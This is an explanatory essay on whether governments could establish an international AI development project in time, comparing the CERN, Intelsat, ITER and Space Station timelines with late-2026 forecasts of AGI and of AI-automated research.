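# Can an International AI Development Project Be Set Up in Time?

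## What is an international AI project, and what could arrive before it?

An international AI project is one in which several governments fund and meaningfully oversee the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers and officials have proposed such projects for years, usually by analogy with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. As of December 2026, no such project has built a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable in existence, and private companies build these systems instead. Governments tend to need years to agree a treaty and open a laboratory, so a company or a single state could develop advanced AI during the negotiations.

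Proposed international AI projects usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter than others. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), written by Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, requires performance equal to that of the most capable humans. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by MacAskill, adds that the AI must also do the work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. AI will take longer to meet a stricter definition, which gives a joint project more time.

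### What counts as a project

MacAskill's note defines an international AGI project as one "sponsored by and meaningfully overseen by the governments of multiple countries". The same two requirements, sponsorship and oversight, apply to projects developing advanced AI in general. A company that takes subsidies from five governments but answers only to its shareholders doesn't qualify, because the governments don't oversee it. A body that inspects other people's data centres doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't develop AI.

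*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the tasks an international body might take on into two groups, one for research, development and access and the other for rulemaking and enforcement. It then sketches four institutions.

| Proposed institution | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin science; politicisation |
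| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), International Civil Aviation Organization | Standards lag behind the technology; states need a reason to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop leading AI and widen access to it | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the Global Fund | Wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities |
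| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | CERN, ITER (the international fusion experiment) | Companies may withhold their models; safety researchers may leave the companies that need them |

Of the four, only the Frontier AI Collaborative could be an international AI project in the full sense, and even it might simply contract with the companies that already have the technology. The AI Safety Project looks more like CERN and would own a lot of compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), but it would study models that companies had agreed to share.

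Most of what governments have created so far falls outside the definition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), written in September 2024 and published the following July, describes a network of AI safety institutes from ten countries and the EU. These government bodies test models that companies train. The governments also meet at regular international summits, but they can issue a declaration promising cooperation without anyone building a laboratory. Belfield proposes expanding the network into an International AI Agency that would audit data centres much as the IAEA checks nuclear sites, but companies would still develop the models.

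Some proposals combine the two roles. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, notes that certain joint research schemes would also stop everyone else from doing the same work, giving the project a monopoly. Such a scheme needs both a laboratory and a worldwide enforcement regime, so it is unlikely to be quicker to arrange than the laboratory alone.

Three historical models come up most often. CERN pools European governments' money to build particle accelerators that no single university could afford. Intelsat was formed by the US and its allies in 1964. Its members jointly owned a global satellite network and had votes according to how much they used it. Airbus began as a government-backed European effort to build airliners that could compete with American ones. The US was not a member of CERN, led Intelsat and was Airbus's competitor. A project's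 relationship with the US probably matters more to its chances than anything in its charter, since leading AI companies are American.

The CERN comparison also leaves the project's aim open. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists several things a "CERN for AI" could do: supply compute to any large research project, train frontier models, apply AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study AI safety. A medical research centre can still be useful if it opens late, but a centre intended to train frontier models has to catch up with the companies already training them.

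### How the idea entered AI policy

Proposals for a joint AI project are older than the current boom. The Institute for Law & AI's review includes Daniel Dewey's proposal for an international project with a monopoly over hazardous AI development, similar in spirit to the 1946 Baruch Plan for nuclear energy. Dewey conceded that it might be politically intractable. The other early proposals were mostly plans for shared science. Luke Kemp and others suggested a UN AI research organisation in 2019, and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted an open "CERN for AI" in which data and knowledge would flow freely. In 2022 a Stanford group recommended a research institute for the US and like-minded allies.

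By 2023 the plans had become larger and the people proposing them more worried. LAION, an open-source AI network, called for a public facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Ho and colleagues published their survey in July. In October Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that a single consortium should be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They did not address whether a moratorium on everyone else was politically feasible, which is a significant omission.

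Later work paid more attention to how a project might start. Belfield suggested a US-led partnership with allies and companies that would begin as a pilot and grow if the pilot went well. Forethought looked to Intelsat because the US had dominated it while sharing some control. But when Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series* in January 2026, it said most of the work was part of a line of research it did not currently plan to pursue. Ten months later, seven European governments announced a joint laboratory.

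### What could arrive first

The alternatives to an international project fall under four heads.

- **Private development.** This is the default, and companies own almost all the advanced chips. Regulation can change it considerably without ending it. Belfield's version has governments require risk assessments before large training runs, audit data centres and eventually decide whether a high-risk model may go on sale.
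- **A US government project.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes three forms: Washington could nationalise the companies, build a separate project, or form a public-private partnership. Any of them would probably need to absorb friendly projects and block adversaries.
- **A Chinese government project.** The same three forms are open to Beijing. MacAskill's note leaves this off its list of main alternatives, and China appears there as a possible competitor or a later member. For a government deciding whether to join a Western project, though, a Chinese project is plainly one of the things that could come first.
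- **A rival bloc.** MacAskill imagines democracies outside the US building an "Airbus for AGI", or threatening to. Countries around China could do likewise.

A rival bloc's laboratory would itself be an international AI project. Someone who wants any multinational control over AI might therefore see a European project as a success, while someone who wants a single coalition that includes the US might see it as an obstacle. MacAskill also lists a UN-led project as an alternative, because the note is mainly about a coalition of democracies.

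Forethought's 2026 note compares an international coalition with a US-only project and with regulated private companies, either of which could get there first. It argues that, compared with a US-only project, a coalition would limit any one country's power, lower the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI, and be more likely to share the benefits. But it would also be more bureaucratic and give spies more places to steal the model from. Compared with regulated private companies, a coalition with a monopoly would face less pressure to race, but it would concentrate power and probably innovate less. MacAskill favors the international project only tentatively, and his main doubt is whether regulated private development would be better.

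Sastry and colleagues are warier, warning that a frontier project could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that centralised control could pass to an oppressive government. Readers who share that fear have less reason to mind if the companies stay ahead.

### From announcement to working laboratory

Governments usually set up an international body in steps. First, one or more governments publicly commit to creating it. Officials then negotiate membership, funding and voting rights. Ministers sign the treaty, which normally shows that their states intend to be bound by it. Each state then ratifies it by its own procedure, often a vote in parliament. Once enough states have ratified it, the treaty enters into force and binds its parties. On the standard route, the new body hires staff, finds a site and starts work only after that.

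A permanent agreement for an international project can take years to negotiate and bring into force. Intelsat's took four, even though its satellites were already in orbit. According to Forethought's history, the first conference opened in February 1969 and delegates agreed the text in May 1971. Governments could sign from that August, and the agreement took effect in February 1973. Intelsat could operate in the meantime because its members had signed an interim agreement in 1964, which let work begin and put off the hardest terms.

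Set-up time therefore means little unless the milestone is specified, and it helps to distinguish four. *Political commitment* is a government's first public promise to create the project. *Legal existence* begins when the body can hold money and sign contracts in its own name. *First operation* is when the body starts the work it was founded to do. *Frontier capability*, for an AI project, means having a system about as good as the best anywhere.

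| Milestone | Intelsat | European Future AI Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | May 1961 | Announced by December 2026 |
| Legal existence | August 1964 (interim terms signed); February 1973 (permanent terms in force) | Awaiting approval |
| First operation | April 1965 (first satellite) | Expected in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Frontier capability | 1969 (global coverage, the nearest equivalent) | Not reached |

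Hadshar and MacAskill say Intelsat took two years to establish, counting from the American law of August 1962 to the interim agreement. Other reasonable start or end points give a little over three years, just under four, eight, or nearly twelve.

In the European column, too, the laboratory could reasonably be called established at its launch, when its legal body is approved, or when operations start. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, announced on 2 December that leaders had "officially launched" the European Future AI Initiative. It also says the European Commission will fast-track approval of the initiative's EDIC, a legal form that lets EU member states run digital projects together, so the launch came before the legal body. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations should start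 in the second quarter of 2027.

An international organization can also exist legally long before it has real power. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and began to gain its stronger inspection powers only in 1997. The Institute for Law & AI cites this history as a reason to doubt that gradual growth would suit a technology developing as fast as AI.

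Unlike the other milestones, frontier capability keeps advancing while a project is being built. A project can meet every date in its plan and still open with a machine that would have led the field when ministers approved it but has since fallen behind. Belfield notes that GPT-4 used 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-2, and that another increase of that size looked possible by 2030. Belfield assumes that compute will continue to drive progress, and accepts that the case for these institutions weakens if more of the progress comes from better algorithms. Better algorithms could make catching up cheaper, but they could also leave a project with a very expensive facility and the wrong methods.

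### Two reasons to hurry

Hadshar and MacAskill give two reasons why speed matters. The first is that there is little time to set up a project if AGI arrives within five years. They published in March 2025, so the five years end in March 2030, which leaves three years and three months from December 2026. Intelsat took about that long to go from President Kennedy's public commitment to signed interim terms, and it had one dominant country pushing for a quick deal. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can disregard this reason.

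Their other reason applies whether or not AGI is near. They argue that a joint project may need to be in place before a less desirable alternative is. The deadline is then the point at which another arrangement becomes too entrenched to replace, which could come decades before AGI. The US government felt similar pressure in the early 1960s, when it wanted Intelsat running before the telephone company AT&T built its own satellite system.

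Forethought's two studies suggest several ways delay could close off a joint project even if AGI is far away. Rising costs could make the project harder to fund. In his note, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments would easily put that much into one project. Other countries could also lose bargaining power. The US currently depends on the Dutch firm ASML and Taiwan's TSMC for essential steps in making advanced chips, which gives the Dutch and Taiwanese governments something to trade. They will have less to trade if the US develops its own industry, or once it owns enough chips. Finally, a leading country that expects its lead to grow has less reason to offer its partners better terms later. The US made such an offer to its Intelsat partners partly because everyone expected the American lead to narrow.

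Forethought's 2026 note accepts that longer timelines could also let democracies outside the US build their own AI capabilities, which would give them more bargaining power. An early alternative need not be permanent, since a national project might later admit allies. The argument should also persuade only people who think the alternative is worse.

Governments could also try to restrict AI development before creating an international project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a treaty that would do this, with the creation of a global project as a condition for ending the treaty. Everyone outside the project would remain restricted. The project would then face no competitor while it was being built, but this approach would require what the paper calls "a perhaps unprecedented level of international coordination".

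## How soon do forecasters expect advanced AI?

Most of the prominent forecasts from late 2026 put AGI, or something close to it, before the end of 2030. A minority of forecasters still expect it to take another decade or more. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because almost every one of them is forecasting a different event.

### What the forecasters mean

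Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind (now part of Google), define AGI very differently. Legg forecasts "Minimal AGI", a term he has used for an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. This is a lower bar than doing essentially all economically useful cognitive work, because a typical person can't design a bridge or read a brain scan. Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, which hardly any human would pass. Examiners would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

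Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, brought his forecast forward in November. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions from several other people that month, as well as the views of many sceptics.

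The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say this will have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of these forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which could automate all white-collar work.

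The researcher Ege Erdil is much less convinced. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he forecast full automation separately from an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and capabilities grow much faster than before. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has a long-running question on general AI whose criteria include some robotic skill as well as thinking.

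| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
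| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | General AI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |

Legg's 65% is compatible with Erdil's median of 2040, because AI that thinks as well as a typical person might still be many years from automating every job. Erdil's disagreement with the AI Futures Project is harder to explain this way, because they are forecasting nearly the same thing and Erdil gives it a lower probability despite allowing an extra year. The Metaculus figures are the oldest in the table and predate most of the evidence described below, so the same forecasters would probably give earlier dates now.

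Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. That is a reason to add some time to Legg's and Hassabis's dates, though this pattern comes from short-range predictions and may not hold for longer ones.

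The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. But in August, even the team's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that the team now thinks had occurred by November.

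### What task lengths can show

Many of these arguments rely on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people complete a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of the results, also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Both horizons refer to human working time, and the model may finish much faster.

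The best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By 20 November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

If that trend continued, models would have a one-year horizon around October 2028. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take a little over six doublings, or about 22 months at 3.6 months each. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. At that slower rate, the date moves to 2030.

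Even if the trend holds, reaching a one-year horizon in October 2028 would not mean reaching AGI. A model with that horizon would still fail half of its year-long projects, and the tasks would still be mostly software. Nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness in using horizons to predict when AI will replace human programmers, and they are unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

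The measurements are also noisy for the longest tasks, because METR has fewer of them and sometimes has to guess how long a person would need. Cotra, who works at METR, cites an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the task set used then as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. The new tasks help, but they make the March 2025 and November 2026 figures less comparable.

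Software tasks also often have answers a computer can check, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR tried to test judgement directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a serious gap because a research laboratory needs people who can choose a promising question.

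Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times what Google observes. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. A more serious problem for the forecasts is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than they implied. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the extrapolation above will be of very little use. However, Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which is the source of the strongest evidence of acceleration.

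### AI that does AI research

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Even with Claude leading a quarter of the work, research might not go much faster if that quarter is the easiest and people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

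METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Its central estimate, based on a score that combines many benchmarks, was that they had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI's contribution raises the pace to about 1.7 times the historical rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7.

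That 1.7 is the biggest reason for their 2027 forecast, and it is less certain than it looks. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). At 1.1, there is almost no acceleration for AI to have caused. The team's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same Anthropic evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

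Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR implies that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may well be right, but a finance ministry deciding whether to pay for a joint laboratory would have to take it on trust.

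OpenAI's evidence is mixed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports weaker results. The company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models, so they still need a lot of supervision.

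### Which event is the deadline?

A joint project must be set up before an alternative becomes too entrenched to replace. That could happen before AGI, once AI does most of the research at a leading company, because the best model would then also be the best tool for building the next one. Suppose a company starts six months ahead and its AI lets it progress 1.7 times as fast as a rival without such help. After a year, it would be more than 14 months ahead, measured at the rival's pace. If the multiplier also rises as the models improve, the lead would grow even faster.

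A new joint laboratory would start in the rival's position or a worse one. It could pay to use the leading companies' public models, but the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the companies also have more powerful unreleased models. The deadline for a project to build frontier AI itself may therefore be closer to the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher than to the arrival of AGI. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Patel's estimate of a "couple of years" for AI that matches the best human researchers implies a date around the end of 2028.

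Such a lead might not be decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both automating their research, so neither has the advantage to itself. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too, which would shrink the lead considerably. Better algorithms also don't produce chips by themselves, so governments with some control over the chip supply could still use that control. Judging by Erdil's 20% estimate, the whole scenario probably won't happen before 2029, but the chance is high enough to affect a government's plans.

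The deadline could also fall well after AGI, because employers may take years to adopt it. They have to reorganise jobs and satisfy regulators, and somebody has to build enough data centres to run the AI at scale. Electricity spread slowly for similar reasons. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but by 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half the mechanical power in American factories. AI should spread faster, since it runs over networks that already exist. Even so, a country that doesn't yet depend on a foreign company's AI could still choose a joint project as its supplier instead.

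Slow deployment would do little to help a joint project that aims to reach the frontier first, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. The extra time mainly helps projects with other aims, such as running AI for public services.

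## How long did CERN, ITER and the Space Station take to set up?

If a joint project has to reach the frontier before AI does most AI research, it may have only one to four years. None of the three best-known scientific collaborations went from a first government commitment to a working facility that quickly. CERN took between six and seven years, and the International Space Station took nearly 17. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, received its first government commitment 41 years ago and isn't due to start research until 2034.

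| Milestone | CERN | ITER | International Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | December 1950 | November 1985 | January 1984 |
| Legal existence | February 1952 (provisional terms signed); September 1954 (permanent terms in force) | October 2007 | September 1988 (first agreement signed); January 1998 (replacement signed) |
| First operation | 1957 (first accelerator) | 2034 (planned) | November 2000 (first crew) |
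| Frontier capability | November 1959 (world's most powerful accelerator) | 2039 (planned start of full fusion experiments) | March 2001 (only station in orbit, the nearest equivalent) |
| Time from commitment to permanent terms | 3 years 9 months | 21 years 11 months | 4 years 8 months (first agreement) |
| Time from commitment to first operation | 6–7 years | 48–49 years (planned) | 16 years 9 months |

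Some of these dates depend on judgement. The Space Station has never strictly had legal existence, because its partners didn't create an organisation that could hold money. They agreed who would build and control which parts, and each space agency kept its own budget. CERN's starting date is debatable too. A physicist proposed the laboratory in December 1949, but no government promised money until Italy did a year later, and only for studies. The permanent treaty took two years and nine months, counting from December 1951, when governments first met to negotiate.

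### CERN began work before its treaty took effect

European physicists wanted a shared laboratory because a new accelerator in California had been producing discoveries since 1947 and no European government was willing to pay for a competitor. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) gives the fullest early chronology. Kowarski directed one of CERN's planning groups, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

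The idea for CERN became public in December 1949 at a conference in Lausanne, where the head of France's atomic energy commission read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. De Broglie proposed a research institution with more money than any national laboratory could have. In June 1950 UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, resolved to help set up regional laboratories, without naming a field of research. Italy pledged money that December, and France and Belgium soon followed, bringing the total to about $10,000.

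Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science work, then chose the experts who would plan the project and had them report to him personally. Governments normally appoint their own experts to represent them from the start of such talks. Auger's group first met in May 1951, and by December it had given the governments a worked-out proposal to negotiate over. The proposal included two accelerators: an ambitious one that would match or surpass any in the world, and a smaller one of a familiar type that could be ready sooner.

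The experts also suggested starting with a cheap temporary body. In February 1952, eleven governments signed an agreement creating a provisional council to plan the laboratory, and within three months enough of them had ratified it for it to take effect. Kowarski attributes this speed to how little money the council asked for. Its senior officers worked part-time from seven different countries. One group designed the smaller accelerator, another designed the larger one, a third planned the site and administration, and a fourth did theoretical physics under Niels Bohr in Copenhagen.

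The council chose Geneva as the site in October 1952, five months after its first session. Copenhagen, Arnhem and a town near Paris had also applied. Many experts had wanted to build CERN around Bohr's institute, and the council kept the theoretical work there until Geneva had suitable buildings. Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953.

Ratification took another 15 months, during which the council kept working. Although it could still legally only supervise planning, it moved staff to Geneva in October 1953, hired an architect and began major excavation on 17 May 1954. The convention entered into force more than four months later, on 29 September, according to CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953). By then CERN had 120 staff. If the parliaments had refused to ratify, much of this work would have been wasted.

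The governments risked fairly little money, though. From May 1952 to September 1954 the provisional body spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3% of the 130 million that planners estimated the permanent laboratory would cost in its first seven years.

After ratification, engineering took most of the time. The smaller accelerator started up in 1957 and the larger one in November 1959. CERN could build the larger one partly because of a better way to focus particle beams, which physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, had invented in 1952. Brookhaven was planning a similar machine, but its scientists helped review CERN's design, and CERN finished first.

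### ITER took 22 years to get a treaty

ITER is supposed to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, could work on an industrial scale. The target is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. ITER's *History* gives most of the main dates up to 2010:

- **November 1985.** The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposes a joint fusion project to President Reagan at their summit in Geneva. A year later the Soviet Union, the US, Japan and the European Community agree to design it together.
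- **1988–2001.** Engineers produce the design, and the members approve the final version in 2001.
- **1998.** The US withdraws.
- **2003.** The US returns, and China and South Korea join. India follows in 2005.
- **June 2005.** The members agree to build in France.
- **21 November 2006.** Ministers from all seven members sign the ITER Agreement.
- **24 October 2007.** The agreement enters into force.
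- **2010.** Construction of the buildings begins.

ITER's design phase took 13 of the 22 years before the treaty, and cost was a major problem. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the projected cost had passed $8 billion by 1998, and the partners postponed construction while they looked for savings. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) reports that the US left that year over costs and management.

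The dispute over where to build ITER lasted 18 months from a ministerial meeting in December 2003, according to ITER's published history. The six members at the time split evenly between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. Either side could have gained a majority by winning over one more member, but the members wanted a unanimous decision. In November 2004 the European side suggested building the reactor with only China and Russia, which both favoured Cadarache. Japan gave way in June 2005. In compensation, it got a separate fusion research programme with Europe, which the two sides formally agreed in February 2007, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics.

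ITER has also been slow since the treaty. The members contribute mostly parts instead of cash. Europe is responsible for almost half the construction cost, and the other six members share the rest equally. Each member also wants its own companies to learn to make the advanced components. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) describes a US law that allows the country to take part only if its share of high-technology manufacturing at least matches its share of the cost.

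This arrangement helped governments justify the spending at home, but it made the reactor harder to build. The steel vessel around the plasma has nine 440-tonne sectors that must fit together to within a few millimetres. Europe was originally going to make seven and South Korea two. South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors in 2016 and finished its four in November 2024. Europe delivered its last one only in autumn 2026, 16 years after its manufacturing effort began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

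Domestic politics can also delay funding that a treaty requires. In December 2007, two months after the ITER treaty entered into force, the US Congress cut that year's planned contribution of $160 million by more than three-quarters.

The date for ITER's first plasma slipped from 2016 to 2019, then to 2020 and 2025, according to a Physics World timeline. An independent report in 2014 said the project was in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the latest delay to the pandemic, unprecedented components that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and optimistic planning. It sets 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs for its main goal. In June 2026, ITER (2026) was still working to this schedule.

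The move from 2025 to 2034 delayed the deuterium-tritium experiments by only four years, because the new plan starts with a more complete machine. The 2025 plasma would have been a brief, low-energy test, and the members would then have spent years installing missing parts. The rise in cost is harder to excuse. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that the original estimate for the whole reactor was €5.9 billion. The estimate for Europe's contribution alone is now €25.8 billion.

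### The Space Station kept changing

On 25 January 1984 Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade and promised to invite other countries. Canada, Japan and Europe accepted in principle between April and June 1985. The detailed negotiations were difficult, according to *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon, 1998), but the partners first made initial agreements that let engineers start work on the early stages together before the negotiations were finished, as CERN's provisional council had done.

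The US, Japan, Canada and nine European countries signed an intergovernmental agreement in September 1988. By then NASA had simplified its first design, which it had decided was too complex. NASA's *Space Station 20th* describes several later redesigns meant to control costs. In June 1993 the US House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the station.

President Clinton invited Russia to join later that year. Russia had little money after the Soviet collapse, but it had long experience of running space stations and could contribute modules intended for its planned successor to Mir, the station it then had in orbit. Russia's entry was the main reason the partners needed a new agreement, which 15 countries signed on 29 January 1998.

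Russia launched Zarya, the first module, on 20 November 1998, less than ten months after the signing. The full set-up took much longer. Engineers had been developing the station for more than a decade, and they kept working while diplomats rewrote the agreement. Russia delivered the module with the crew's living quarters about two years late because it was short of money. The first crew arrived on 2 November 2000, more than six years after Reagan's deadline. Mir left orbit the following March, according to Aviation Week's *A Timeline Of The International Space Station*.

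Negotiation took up less than a third of the station's 17 years. The original partners reached their agreement after four years and eight months, then waited another decade for the first module. The US paid for most of the station and controlled the design, so each change in US plans delayed the other partners.

### Would an AI project take as long?

An AI project could avoid much of the wait for hardware that slows large scientific projects. Building a large scientific machine takes a long time even when the institution already exists and has no treaty to negotiate or site to dispute. In *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (Arduini, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), CERN's planners say they need key decisions and initial funding between 2028 and 2030 to have a new collider running by the second half of the 2040s.

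AI companies, by contrast, train their models in data centres full of mass-produced chips, and many of these data centres already exist. A joint project could rent one, or a government could requisition one on its own territory if it were willing to face the lawsuits. Either way, staff might start training models within months of getting the money.

However, the companies that own the chips want them for their own models. A government can also requisition only the chips on its own territory, which favours the US. A coalition without the US would have to rent whatever chips American companies were willing to offer, or buy its own and wait for delivery.

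Renting wouldn't shorten the negotiations either. CERN's permanent treaty took three years and nine months, and the Space Station's first agreement took almost a year longer. ITER needed about six years to get from an approved design to a treaty in force. An AI project that insisted on a full treaty before starting could easily use up all the time saved by renting. A treaty may still help keep a laboratory going for 70 years, as CERN has. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who campaign for a European "CERN for AI", credit CERN's success partly to its binding treaty, which they say provides legitimacy and stable funding.

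CERN's provisional council is a better model for a project that must start quickly. Governments signed its founding agreement 14 months after Italy's pledge, and the council first met three months later. An AI project that combined a similar agreement with rented chips could plausibly begin work in under 18 months.

The weakness of this plan is its cost. CERN could start cheaply because it spent its first two years on drawings, recruitment and a little digging, whereas a project that wants a frontier model soon must pay for huge amounts of compute early. CERN needed 3% of its total cost at the same stage, and even 3% of MacAskill's $1 trillion training run would be $30 billion. Parliaments are unlikely to approve that as readily as earlier ones approved a planning committee. A provisional body could still hire researchers, study safety and train smaller models, so the CERN method suits a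 project with modest early aims much better than one that wants a frontier model quickly.

The military value of AI would probably delay an international project further. CERN's founders faced a milder form of this problem, because atomic energy attracted both public money and secrecy. They chose high-energy physics because it was close to nuclear research but avoided uranium fission, which was a forbidden subject. Their convention bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, as CERN's *Where did it all begin?* explains. A medical AI laboratory could adopt similar rules, but a frontier project could hardly do so, because a model that is good at writing software is also useful for attacking it, and publishing the model would give it to everyone.

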